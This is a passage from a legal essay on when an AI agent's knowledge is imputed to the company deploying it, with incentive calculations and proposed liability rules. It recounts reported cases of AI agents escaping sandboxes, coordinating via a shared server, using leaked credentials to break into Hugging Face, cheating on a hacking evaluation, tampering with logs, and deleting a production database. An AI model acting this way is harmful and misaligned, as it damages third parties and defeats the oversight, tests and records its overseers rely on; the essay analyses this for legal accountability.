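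A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, which makes the principal responsible for it. If Isabella learns of the break-in and uses Henry's letter to bargain down the price, she may have ratified the break-in. Ratification generally requires her to know the material facts. Knowledge imputed to her from the agent doesn't count, because otherwise an agent could help to ratify its own misconduct just by being aware of it.

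Imputation has different limits. Under section 5.03, it depends on whether a fact is material to the agent's duties, and the lien is material however the agent found it. Isabella could therefore escape liability for the break-in and still take the land subject to Maisie's claim. She might argue that the letter was private, so the agent owed Henry a duty not to pass on its contents. But it would be odd if she were better off against Maisie when the agent broke into the account than when it read the same letter with Henry's permission.

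If a court extended these rules to software, a company could try to escape liability by saying that its AI agent had exceeded its authority, as critics of the analogy fear. The scope test would make that defence harder. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out, a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. A human employee who did that would usually still be within the scope of employment.

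### From a message board to Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are computer environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. The agents got software packages from a shared internal server. On 8 May, an agent that could not reach the files it needed for a task tried to get online through this server and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own, using the server as a message board.

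By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator-level access to the server. A monitoring tool alerted staff the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

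Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. Staff investigated on 5 July, found that the agents had taken over the server, and shut it down. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and over the following days they used another flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted the credentials on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

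Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking its own network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

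On the day OpenAI published its technical report, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the investigation. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

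Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of the effort to cheat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

### When did OpenAI know?

Whether OpenAI is deemed to know something depends on the fact in question as well as the rule. A human-awareness rule counts only what OpenAI's employees realised. A reason-to-know rule adds what a reasonable person would have inferred from the information those employees had. Full imputation also counts what the AI agents had found, whether or not any employee looked at it.

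| Fact | Human awareness | Reason to know | Full imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were leaving each other messages | About 26 May | About 26 May | 12 or 13 May |
| Agents had taken over the server | 5 July | Arguably 27 June | 26 June |
| Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July, or arguably 17 July | 11 July |

The staff who responded on 27 June were responsible for assessing security alerts, so the ordinary law of imputation would treat OpenAI as knowing what they knew, regardless of when its leaders found out. The same is probably true of the team that saw the message board in May, if watching the agents was part of its work.

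The case for 17 July depends on combining information. By then Hugging Face had described about 17,000 actions, carried out very quickly with little or no human direction. Some OpenAI employees knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission, and some knew that agents had taken over a server. Someone with all this information might have suspected OpenAI's agents. But "reason to know" requires a stronger inference than suspicion, and the information may have been spread among several teams. Under Bownes's reasoning in the bank's case, a court could add the teams' knowledge together. A German court would ask whether OpenAI should have arranged for the teams to share what they knew. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

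The third row makes the most difference to Hugging Face. Under full imputation, OpenAI knew of the break-in while it was happening and failed to warn Hugging Face for more than a week. Under a human-awareness rule, OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it ended and told Hugging Face the same day.

OpenAI would have a weak case for using the adverse-interest exception to avoid full imputation, even though it could argue that the agents were disloyal because they tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI had given the agents the test to solve, and it had trained the research model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to work with other agents. On DeMott's account, the principal set these incentives, so its agents' concealment should not protect it.

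OpenAI has described the agents' conduct in two ways that favour different answers on scope. Its technical report calls the actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations, which sounds like assigned work done badly. A shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which sounds more like an independent course of conduct. Both descriptions are fair, just as a student who steals the answers to an exam is both trying to pass it and defeating its purpose. But an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment only if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. The agents were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had told them to take, so the analogy with employment favours Hugging Face.

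Hugging Face may not need any of these theories. By 6 July, OpenAI's own staff knew that its agents had escaped their restrictions before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. That is good evidence of negligence, which depends on foreseeing a risk, not on knowing about a particular break-in. OpenAI's best answer is that it had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents used a new one. That answer is less persuasive because the agents had already shown, twice in six weeks, that they would look for new flaws.

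### The missing intention

At the Senate hearing where Painter spoke, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in one of the long reports on the incident. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

If an employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have everything they need, because they would have a person who broke in, knew it was forbidden and meant to do it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. No person at OpenAI told the agents to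 enter Hugging Face's systems, and nobody there seems to have known about it until a week after it ended. The agents may have behaved as if they intended it, but the law does not treat them as people who can commit a crime.

The Act requires intentional access, and Ferguson's view of AI agents as tools does not supply the missing intention. Neither does full imputation, which attributes only an agent's knowledge to its principal. A court could follow Chopra and White and judge the agents' intentions by what they did. The agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold the answers, and they used other people's credentials to get in. But the court would then have to attribute that intention to OpenAI, although no employee had committed a crime. It is unlikely to do so without new legislation, because American courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

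In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a possible way around the problem. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that it might be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. But the recklessness in that provision relates to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Even if OpenAI ran its test recklessly, it may not have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

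Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, though inadequately, to keep its agents out of them.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its models could do this. He is right that later companies know about the risk, and OpenAI had its own warnings in May and June. But knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is doing so. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act as it stands for these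 hacks. Under an executive order of June 2026, the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for illegal access, but the order cannot remove the requirement of intention.

Ohm wants Congress to fill the gap. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths. Victims can already bring civil claims under the Act, but only if someone has violated it, so a new right to sue would help them only if it did not require the same intention as the Act.

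Knowledge could matter more in a case now before a California court. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group is not asking for damages but wants an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Much of the California statute concerns people who "knowingly" access a computer or its data without permission. If the court imputed the agents' knowledge to OpenAI and treated their access as OpenAI's act, the group would have established much of its case. Under a human-awareness rule, it would have to argue that OpenAI's knowledge of the earlier escapes was enough.

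Even full imputation may not cover every such incident. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Cohen and colleagues explain that a configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic had the transcripts but did not find the incidents until it reviewed them after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the organisations had not noticed anything. But if a model treated a real server as part of the exercise, it did not know that its access was unauthorised, so there would be no such knowledge to impute to Anthropic. At most, a court could say that the model had reason to know, if something in its context showed that the server was real.

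### The FTC's investigation

The FTC doesn't have to prove an intention to hack, because the federal law it enforces bans unfair or deceptive business practices even when nobody meant harm. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the agency could treat unauthorised hacks by AI agents as such a practice. To obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, however, the FTC must show actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. The second standard is close to reason to know.

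On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents. The investigation still appears to be open, with no charges announced against either company. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), published on 2 December, Republicans complain that the federal government is not enforcing its existing laws.

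The FTC may struggle to present a break-in at another company as a harm to consumers, although the agents did use Hugging Face users' credentials. The subpoenas could still matter for private lawsuits if the documents become public. OpenAI's technical report mentions an "internal team" and "on-call response staff" without naming anyone, but internal messages could show who saw the warnings in May and June, how they interpreted them and whom they told.

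### When the deployer is the victim

In April 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's production database. The agent went beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did, but PocketOS was both the deployer and the victim, and no outsider's claim depended on what PocketOS knew.

If a customer had sued PocketOS for failing to keep the customer's data available, the claim would probably have depended on their contract or on whether PocketOS had taken reasonable care. The customer would not have needed to prove that PocketOS knew the deletion was about to happen.

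Imputation could matter if PocketOS sued the agent's supplier. The supplier might argue that PocketOS knew, through its agent, what the agent was about to do. PocketOS could respond with the same argument from *Bilta* and *Singularis* that Isabella could use against the developer of a deceitful agent, provided the supplier had a duty to protect PocketOS from destructive errors.

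## Would deemed knowledge make principals look harder or look away?

PocketOS would have been glad to know what its agent was about to do. Other principals would sometimes rather not know, because knowledge can make them liable. DeMott expects imputation to make them look harder, since they gain nothing by not asking what the agent has learned. But a principal can also avoid imputed knowledge by choosing an agent that never finds bad news.

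### When monitoring raises the bill

Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, analysed a similar problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Companies are strictly liable for many of their employees' crimes. Arlen argued that this can discourage companies from watching their employees, although it ought to encourage them to do so.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate the argument with a small example. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, which reduces the fines a company can expect. It also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the offences that still happen, which increases them. Suppose that without monitoring five employees break the law, and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5. With monitoring only three do so, but the probability of detection rises to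 1/2. If the fine for each detected offence is F:

expected fines without monitoring = 5 × 1/5 × F = F

expected fines with monitoring = 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F

Monitoring prevents two offences but raises the company's expected fines by half, and the company also has to pay for the monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it widens the gap between the expected fines with monitoring and without it. Arlen and Kraakman mention a real case in which the government got evidence against a securities firm, Princeton Newport, from the firm's own documents and recordings of its traders' phone calls.

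An AI agent's log could be used against its principal in the same way, but the benefit of monitoring is different. The scooter maker's purchasing agent doesn't deter anyone from making bad batteries, and reading its findings helps only if the company can act on them in time.

### The cost of reading the findings

Suppose a firm's AI agent may come across a danger to the public. The danger has a 10% chance of arising and will cost its victims $10 million unless the firm fixes it. If it arises, the agent has an 80% chance of noticing it. Having staff read the agent's findings costs $100,000 and lets the firm fix 75% of the dangers the agent notices, at $50,000 each. The firm has to compensate the victims only if the law treats it as having known of the danger.

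The probability that the danger arises and the agent notices it is 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.08. A firm that reads the findings can therefore expect to pay:

reading = $100,000

repairs = 0.08 × 0.75 × $50,000 = $3,000

dangers noticed but not fixed = 0.08 × 0.25 × $10 million = $200,000

total = $303,000

If only human awareness counts, a firm that ignores the findings pays nothing, because nobody there ever knows of a danger. Reading them costs the firm $303,000, and would cost $104,000 even if its staff could fix every danger they read about. If the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the firm, reading the findings still costs $303,000, but ignoring them costs 0.08 × $10 million, or $800,000. DeMott's prediction is then correct for a firm that already has this agent.

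However, the firm can avoid paying anything under either rule by replacing the agent with one that detects no dangers. To remove that option, the law would have to hold the firm liable for dangers a reasonable system would have found. If a reasonable system detects 80% of dangers, the firm would then also pay $800,000 with an agent that detects none.

| | Ignore the findings | Read the findings | Use an agent that notices nothing |
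|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost if only human awareness counts | $0 | $303,000 | $0 |
| Firm's cost if the law imputes the agent's knowledge | $800,000 | $303,000 | $0 |
| Firm's cost if it also answers for what a reasonable system would have found | $800,000 | $303,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost to the firm and victims together | $1,000,000 | $503,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last row includes the harm from dangers that the agent misses. Reading the findings is clearly best for everyone taken together, but it is the firm's cheapest choice only under the third rule.

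The most important assumption is that liability depends on knowledge, as it does in fraud. If the victims could recover without proving what the firm knew, as they often can in product liability, the firm would face the full $1 million whether it ignored its agent or had a blind one.

The exact costs matter less. With imputation, reading is worthwhile if the firm can fix at least 13% of the dangers its agent notices, or if reading costs less than $597,000. Enough false alarms could push the cost above that. The blind agent is also less attractive if noticing things helps make an agent useful. A purchasing agent that can't understand a laboratory report will probably buy worse batteries, and the firm would keep an agent that can understand it if that agent was worth at least $303,000 more.

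I have also assumed that victims can always prove what the agent found.

If nobody reads the agent's findings and the software soon deletes them, victims may be able to prove their case only some of the time. Reports that staff have read and discussed are much harder to lose. If victims can always prove what staff read, but can prove what the agent found less than 38% of the time when nobody read it, ignoring the findings is again cheaper than reading them, even with imputation. This is a new form of Arlen's problem, because reading prevents harm but also produces evidence.

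### What a reasonable system would have found

In Perrier's example of how the third rule might work, a bank keeps an old rule-based system for detecting money laundering, although its competitors have moved to far more effective software and the bank has the data and staff to do the same. When the system misses a large laundering scheme, a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of it. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, similarly thinks that most harm from AI can be traced to corporate failures such as poor testing, selection or supervision, which a court can judge without finding that anyone knew of the danger.

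But a court has to decide what a reasonable system would notice, which is difficult. In the example, if the court decided that a reasonable system would notice less than about 30% of dangers, the blind agent would again be cheaper than reading. Arlen and Kraakman warn that firms will monitor too little if courts set the standard too low, and too much if they set it too high. But they think even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They also expect courts to be better at judging equipment, such as video cameras, than human diligence. An AI agent is closer to equipment in this respect, because an expert can run it and a competing product on the same documents and count what each one misses.

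### Wilful blindness

The test for wilful blindness that Perrier adopts comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, and there were no US patent markings on it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents its own fryer might infringe, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He didn't find SEB's patent.

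Pentalpha was liable for encouraging an American retailer's infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and that a jury could easily find that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. The Court could see no motive for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, though he thought the same facts might show that Pentalpha actually knew. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the majority's test could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

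A firm would be in much the same position as Pentalpha if it suspected a defect, asked its AI agent to confirm that the product was safe, and withheld the test reports from it. But the Court kept the doctrine narrow. It rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, and required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

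A 10% chance that a product is dangerous does not make the danger highly probable. A firm with 30 products, each carrying that risk independently, can be about 96% sure that at least one is dangerous (1 − 0.9³⁰). But it doesn't know which one, and that kind of general knowledge was not enough in the case against YouTube. A firm that buys a blind agent before it suspects anything does not meet the test either.

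The position changes once somebody has a specific suspicion. Perrier imagines a data scientist who notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial. A simple test would confirm it, but her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her to keep to the agreed analysis. If she had seen enough to make the side effect highly probable, that instruction would satisfy the *Global-Tech* test. A decision to filter out alerts from a system the firm knows to be reliable might also satisfy it.

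### Directors' duties

Company law could deal with the choice of a blind agent more directly, because it requires directors to set up ways of learning about trouble. In *Caremark* (1996), quoted in *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), a Delaware court said a board must assure itself that "appropriate information will come to its attention in a timely manner". Directors can be personally liable if they don't try to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously fail to monitor it.

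The standard is hard to meet. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) quotes its requirement of a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and explains that Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying for negligence but not for bad faith. It adds that overseeing AI has no settled minimum like the one for audit committees, so directors can't be sure when they have done enough.

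The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI leaves this standard unchanged. Directors are not liable merely because their software missed something, since they can't consciously disregard a warning they never received. But they can receive warnings about the software itself. A fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise, and so may complaints from whistleblowers or regulators about problems the software never reported.

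That makes a blind agent risky for the directors of a large company. A working agent that watches 100 independent risks like the one in the example should report about eight dangers. The chance that it would report none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200, so a board that saw no reports would have good reason to ask whether the agent worked. With a single risk, a working agent reports nothing 92% of the time, so the lack of a report is little evidence that the agent is blind.

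Such claims have rarely succeeded. The D&O Diary notes that the Delaware court dismissed *Caremark* claims over data breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a public company's director to reach trial.

In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) argues that the original Caremark doctrine failed because it let directors decide what to oversee. They could review policies and training but avoid reports of actual misconduct, since they would have had to stop any misconduct they learned about. She would require boards to obtain information about suspected serious misconduct and weaknesses in the systems meant to detect it, and she finds signs of such duties in recent Delaware cases. She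 opposes making directors strictly liable for whatever their companies detect, because they would then resist detection.

Even under her version, directors who breach the duty compensate the company for its losses, not the people it injured. If the company owes its victims nothing because its agent was blind, it may have little loss for its directors to cover. *Caremark* therefore supports, but can't replace, a rule that holds companies responsible for what a reasonable system would have found.

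### Safe harbours

Legislators can also reward firms for reading and reporting what their agents find. Suppose the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the firm, but when the firm hasn't read the agent's findings, victims can prove them only 30% of the time. Ignoring the findings then costs the firm $240,000, which is less than the $303,000 it costs to read them. If the law halved the damages for a firm that read its agent's findings and reported the dangers, reading would cost $203,000 and the firm would do it. Multiplying everyone's damages by more than about 2.6 would also make reading cheaper than ignoring. But Arlen and Kraakman object that raising penalties this way makes firms spend too much on prevention and produce too little.

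A safe harbour is useful only to a firm that would otherwise be liable. If only human awareness counts, then even with complete immunity for firms that read their agents' findings, reading them would still cost a firm $103,000 and ignoring them would cost nothing. If the law imputes the agent's knowledge but doesn't hold the firm to what a reasonable system would have found, using a blind agent still costs the firm nothing. Complete immunity would also leave victims to bear the harm from dangers that the firm noticed and couldn't fix. Arlen and Kraakman add that a firm that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will do too much of the activity that causes it. They would keep a substantial penalty even for firms that do everything required, and impose a higher one on firms that don't.

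American authorities have tried several versions. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes. The Justice Department's antitrust division said in 1993, and the Environmental Protection Agency said in 1995, that they would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took appropriate steps to prevent, report and correct offences. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states gave companies some privilege to keep their environmental audits out of evidence.

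The spread of these schemes shows that legislators and prosecutors liked the idea, but not that it worked. Arlen and Kraakman judged both the sentencing guidelines and the audit privileges flawed because neither gave companies enough reason to monitor, investigate and report. Where liability depends on knowledge, a privilege can also hide the best evidence of what a company knew, as it did with Workday's bias tests. Reducing the penalty encourages monitoring without hiding the results.

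In later work, Arlen argues that American enforcement agencies have so little money that companies regularly expect to profit from breaking the law, and she cites research on firms that committed hundreds of undetected violations a year. A company that doesn't expect to be penalised has little use for a discount on the penalty. If an agent's findings went unread and victims could prove them only 10% of the time, ignoring them would cost $80,000, which is less than reading them would cost even with complete immunity. A safe harbour for AI monitoring would therefore need to be paired with a rule requiring firms to keep their agents' logs.

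## What rules have been proposed, and how do they decide the same cases?

In the incentive calculation, the firm behaved best when it was held responsible for what a reasonable system would have found. Most scholars who have proposed rules for automated companies started instead from the worry that a company that replaces employees with software may never be guilty of anything, because a company is usually guilty only if one of its employees is.

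### Software in an employee's job

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, described this problem in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). If a bank's trader buys shares on inside information, American law attributes the trader's state of mind to the bank. If the bank's trading algorithm does the same, the law has no state of mind to attribute, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental states. As a result, Diamantis expects companies to automate before they have tested the software properly.

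*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers hold. It relies on a theory from the philosophy of mind that a person's mind includes anything that sufficiently helps them to think, such as a calculator. A company's mind would then include the algorithms it thinks with. Diamantis proposes a rule of parity. When an algorithm does an employee's job, a court should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved in the same way.

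In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis adds a test under which a company would answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The test is hard to apply to the scooter maker because it benefits from the purchasing agent, but the deployer and the developer control most of what the agent does.

A deeper problem with parity is that the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. A trader who buys just before a takeover may have had a tip or been lucky. A court can look for the tip in an AI agent's context, so parity works fairly well for knowledge, but it is less helpful for intent. Parity also gives no clear answer when an agent does something no employee could have done, such as reading ten thousand documents in an afternoon.

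### A company's mind in its procedures

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, thinks a court can tell what a company knows and intends from its systems, policies and practices, without needing a guilty employee or a substitute for one. In *Guilty Corporate Minds*, Bant (2022) compares the company to someone following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to make a cake and knows what flour is. Automating a step in the company's systems makes no more difference than the cook using a food processor.

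Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, reject adding up what employees know, because a company is more than the sum of its staff. They want courts to look at how the company actually operates, even where that differs from its official policies. The Law Commission of England and Wales did not recommend the theory as an immediate reform, but thought it might be useful in future for specific offences. Bant writes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that the High Court of Australia has endorsed and applied the theory.

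On this theory, a court considering the Hugging Face break-in could ask what how OpenAI handles warnings reveals about the company, without finding one employee who understood everything. The staff's advice in June to let the hacking test continue would count against OpenAI, but the company blocked the weaknesses it had found before it resumed the tests in July, which would count in its favour.

Bant's theory is better at showing a company's habits and general knowledge than its knowledge of a particular fact. The scooter maker's purchasing procedure might show that it cares more about price than safety, but it can't show that the company knew about one laboratory report.

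### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay point out that courts infer intent from conduct because they can't observe it directly, and that they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold a person or company responsible for it. They propose five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

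They support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working server program while the test environment produced one fault after another. It often changed its method or gave up, but it never switched goals. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them. Courts commonly infer purpose from such behaviour in people.

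However, opacity and a risky setting are reasons for holding someone liable, and they don't make it more likely that a system acted purposefully. Gervais and Nay would accept this, since they regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, but a court could then give those reasons directly without calling them intent. The factors also work badly when an AI agent deceives its own principal. The more initiative and persistence Isabella's agent shows in hiding Maisie's lien, the stronger the case for attributing its deceit to Isabella, whom it deceived. To avoid this, Gervais and Nay would need to borrow the adverse-interest exception along with the rest of agency law.

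Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use similar evidence to trace blame to people. A court would examine the AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. It would then draw a graph of how the developer, the deployer, the user and the software contributed to the harm. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent also creates several reports the user never asked for, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software.

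The graph should help prove carelessness, because a missing safety feature is usually some person's failure. It is less useful for proving knowledge. If the agent predicted that the copying would be unlawful and told no one, its prediction doesn't show that anyone on the graph knew.

### Doing without a state of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would mostly drop the question of what anyone knew. Where a person would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI system acted reasonably. They argue that the law requires proof of a state of mind largely to protect human freedom. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people would otherwise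 be afraid to speak, a fear that software doesn't have. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

Gervais and Nay call Ayres and Balkin's position "metaphysical denial". That is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would also have the law presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A better criticism is that people, not software, pay the damages. Those people can be deterred, and the new standard might treat them more harshly than if they had used human agents. If Isabella's human agent, Bernard, honestly but carelessly sells a forgery as a Vermeer, she has not committed fraud. If her software makes the same mistake, she might be liable as if she had committed fraud, because using the software was unreasonable.

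Petrin sees less need for new rules. He thinks AI strains rules that depend on an individual human's fault, and that rules requiring knowledge or intent are "equally vulnerable". But he finds only two real gaps, both narrow. The first arises when everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. The second arises when an offence requires knowledge or intent that no person or company had, and the victim cannot sue for negligence.

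Strict liability would close both gaps, since the victim would not need to prove fault or knowledge. Petrin opposes it as a general rule because the risks of AI vary so much between uses, but he accepts it for particular uses. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that it would discourage companies from using AI agents unless those companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Ayres and Balkin describe a compromise that US Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed in December 2023. Their bill would have removed the scienter requirement for certain breaches of securities law involving AI, and made people strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

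California took a smaller step in October 2025 with AB 316. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can no longer defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, argue that others share the fault, and raise any other defence.

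Removing a defence also doesn't prove the claimant's case. If Isabella's AI agent sells Junius the forged Vermeer in California, she can't defend herself by saying that it acted on its own, but he must still prove that she knew about the forgery. Similarly, in the Californian lawsuit over computer access, OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted on their own, but it can deny that it "knowingly" accessed anything.

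Liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, so Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's known unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer accepted. This is a good answer to defendants, who will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent did.

### Four rules and four cases

When it comes to deciding cases, the choice is between four rules:

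- **Human awareness only.** The principal knows what people working for it know. This is roughly how American law now treats software.
- **Full imputation.** The principal also knows what its AI agent knows. Diamantis comes closest to this, and Gervais and Nay would often reach the same result in civil cases.
- **A reasonable information system.** The principal knows what such a system would have revealed to it. The German duty to organise knowledge works this way, Perrier's metric could help to apply it, and Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonableness is similar but broader.
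- **Liability without knowledge.** The principal is liable whatever anyone knew.

Bant's theory falls between full imputation and the reasonable-system rule, because she judges the system a company actually has. Mukherjee and Chang offer a way to gather evidence, which a court could use under several of the rules. AB 316 is compatible with all four rules.

The table applies each rule to four cases. In the first, the scooter maker runs its own purchasing agent, which opens a report that the batteries can catch fire, tells nobody and buys them. In the second, three copies of the bridge contractor's agent each hold one of the facts that together prove an invoice false. In the third, Isabella's agent finds Maisie's lien and tells Isabella there isn't one. In the fourth, Isabella's agent learns of the lien by breaking into Henry's email, although she had told it to search only public records.

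| Case | Human awareness only | Full imputation | A reasonable information system | Liability without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported defect | The maker did not know | The maker knew | The maker knew, if a reasonable system would have passed on the report | The maker compensates the rider anyway |
| Scattered facts | The contractor did not know | Depends on whether the court adds the facts together | The contractor knew, because matching invoices is routine | The contractor repays the overcharge anyway |
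| Deliberate concealment | Isabella takes the land free of the lien | The lien binds her, unless the adverse-interest exception applies | The lien binds her only if a reasonable system would have revealed it | The lien binds her anyway |
| Unauthorised act | Isabella takes the land free of the lien | The lien binds her | Isabella probably takes the land free of the lien | The lien binds her anyway |

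In the battery case, the maker can claim ignorance only under the human-awareness rule. Strict liability compensates the rider whether or not the maker knew of the danger, but it doesn't settle whether the maker should pay punitive damages for knowingly selling a dangerous product. The rider needs full imputation or the reasonable-system rule for those damages.

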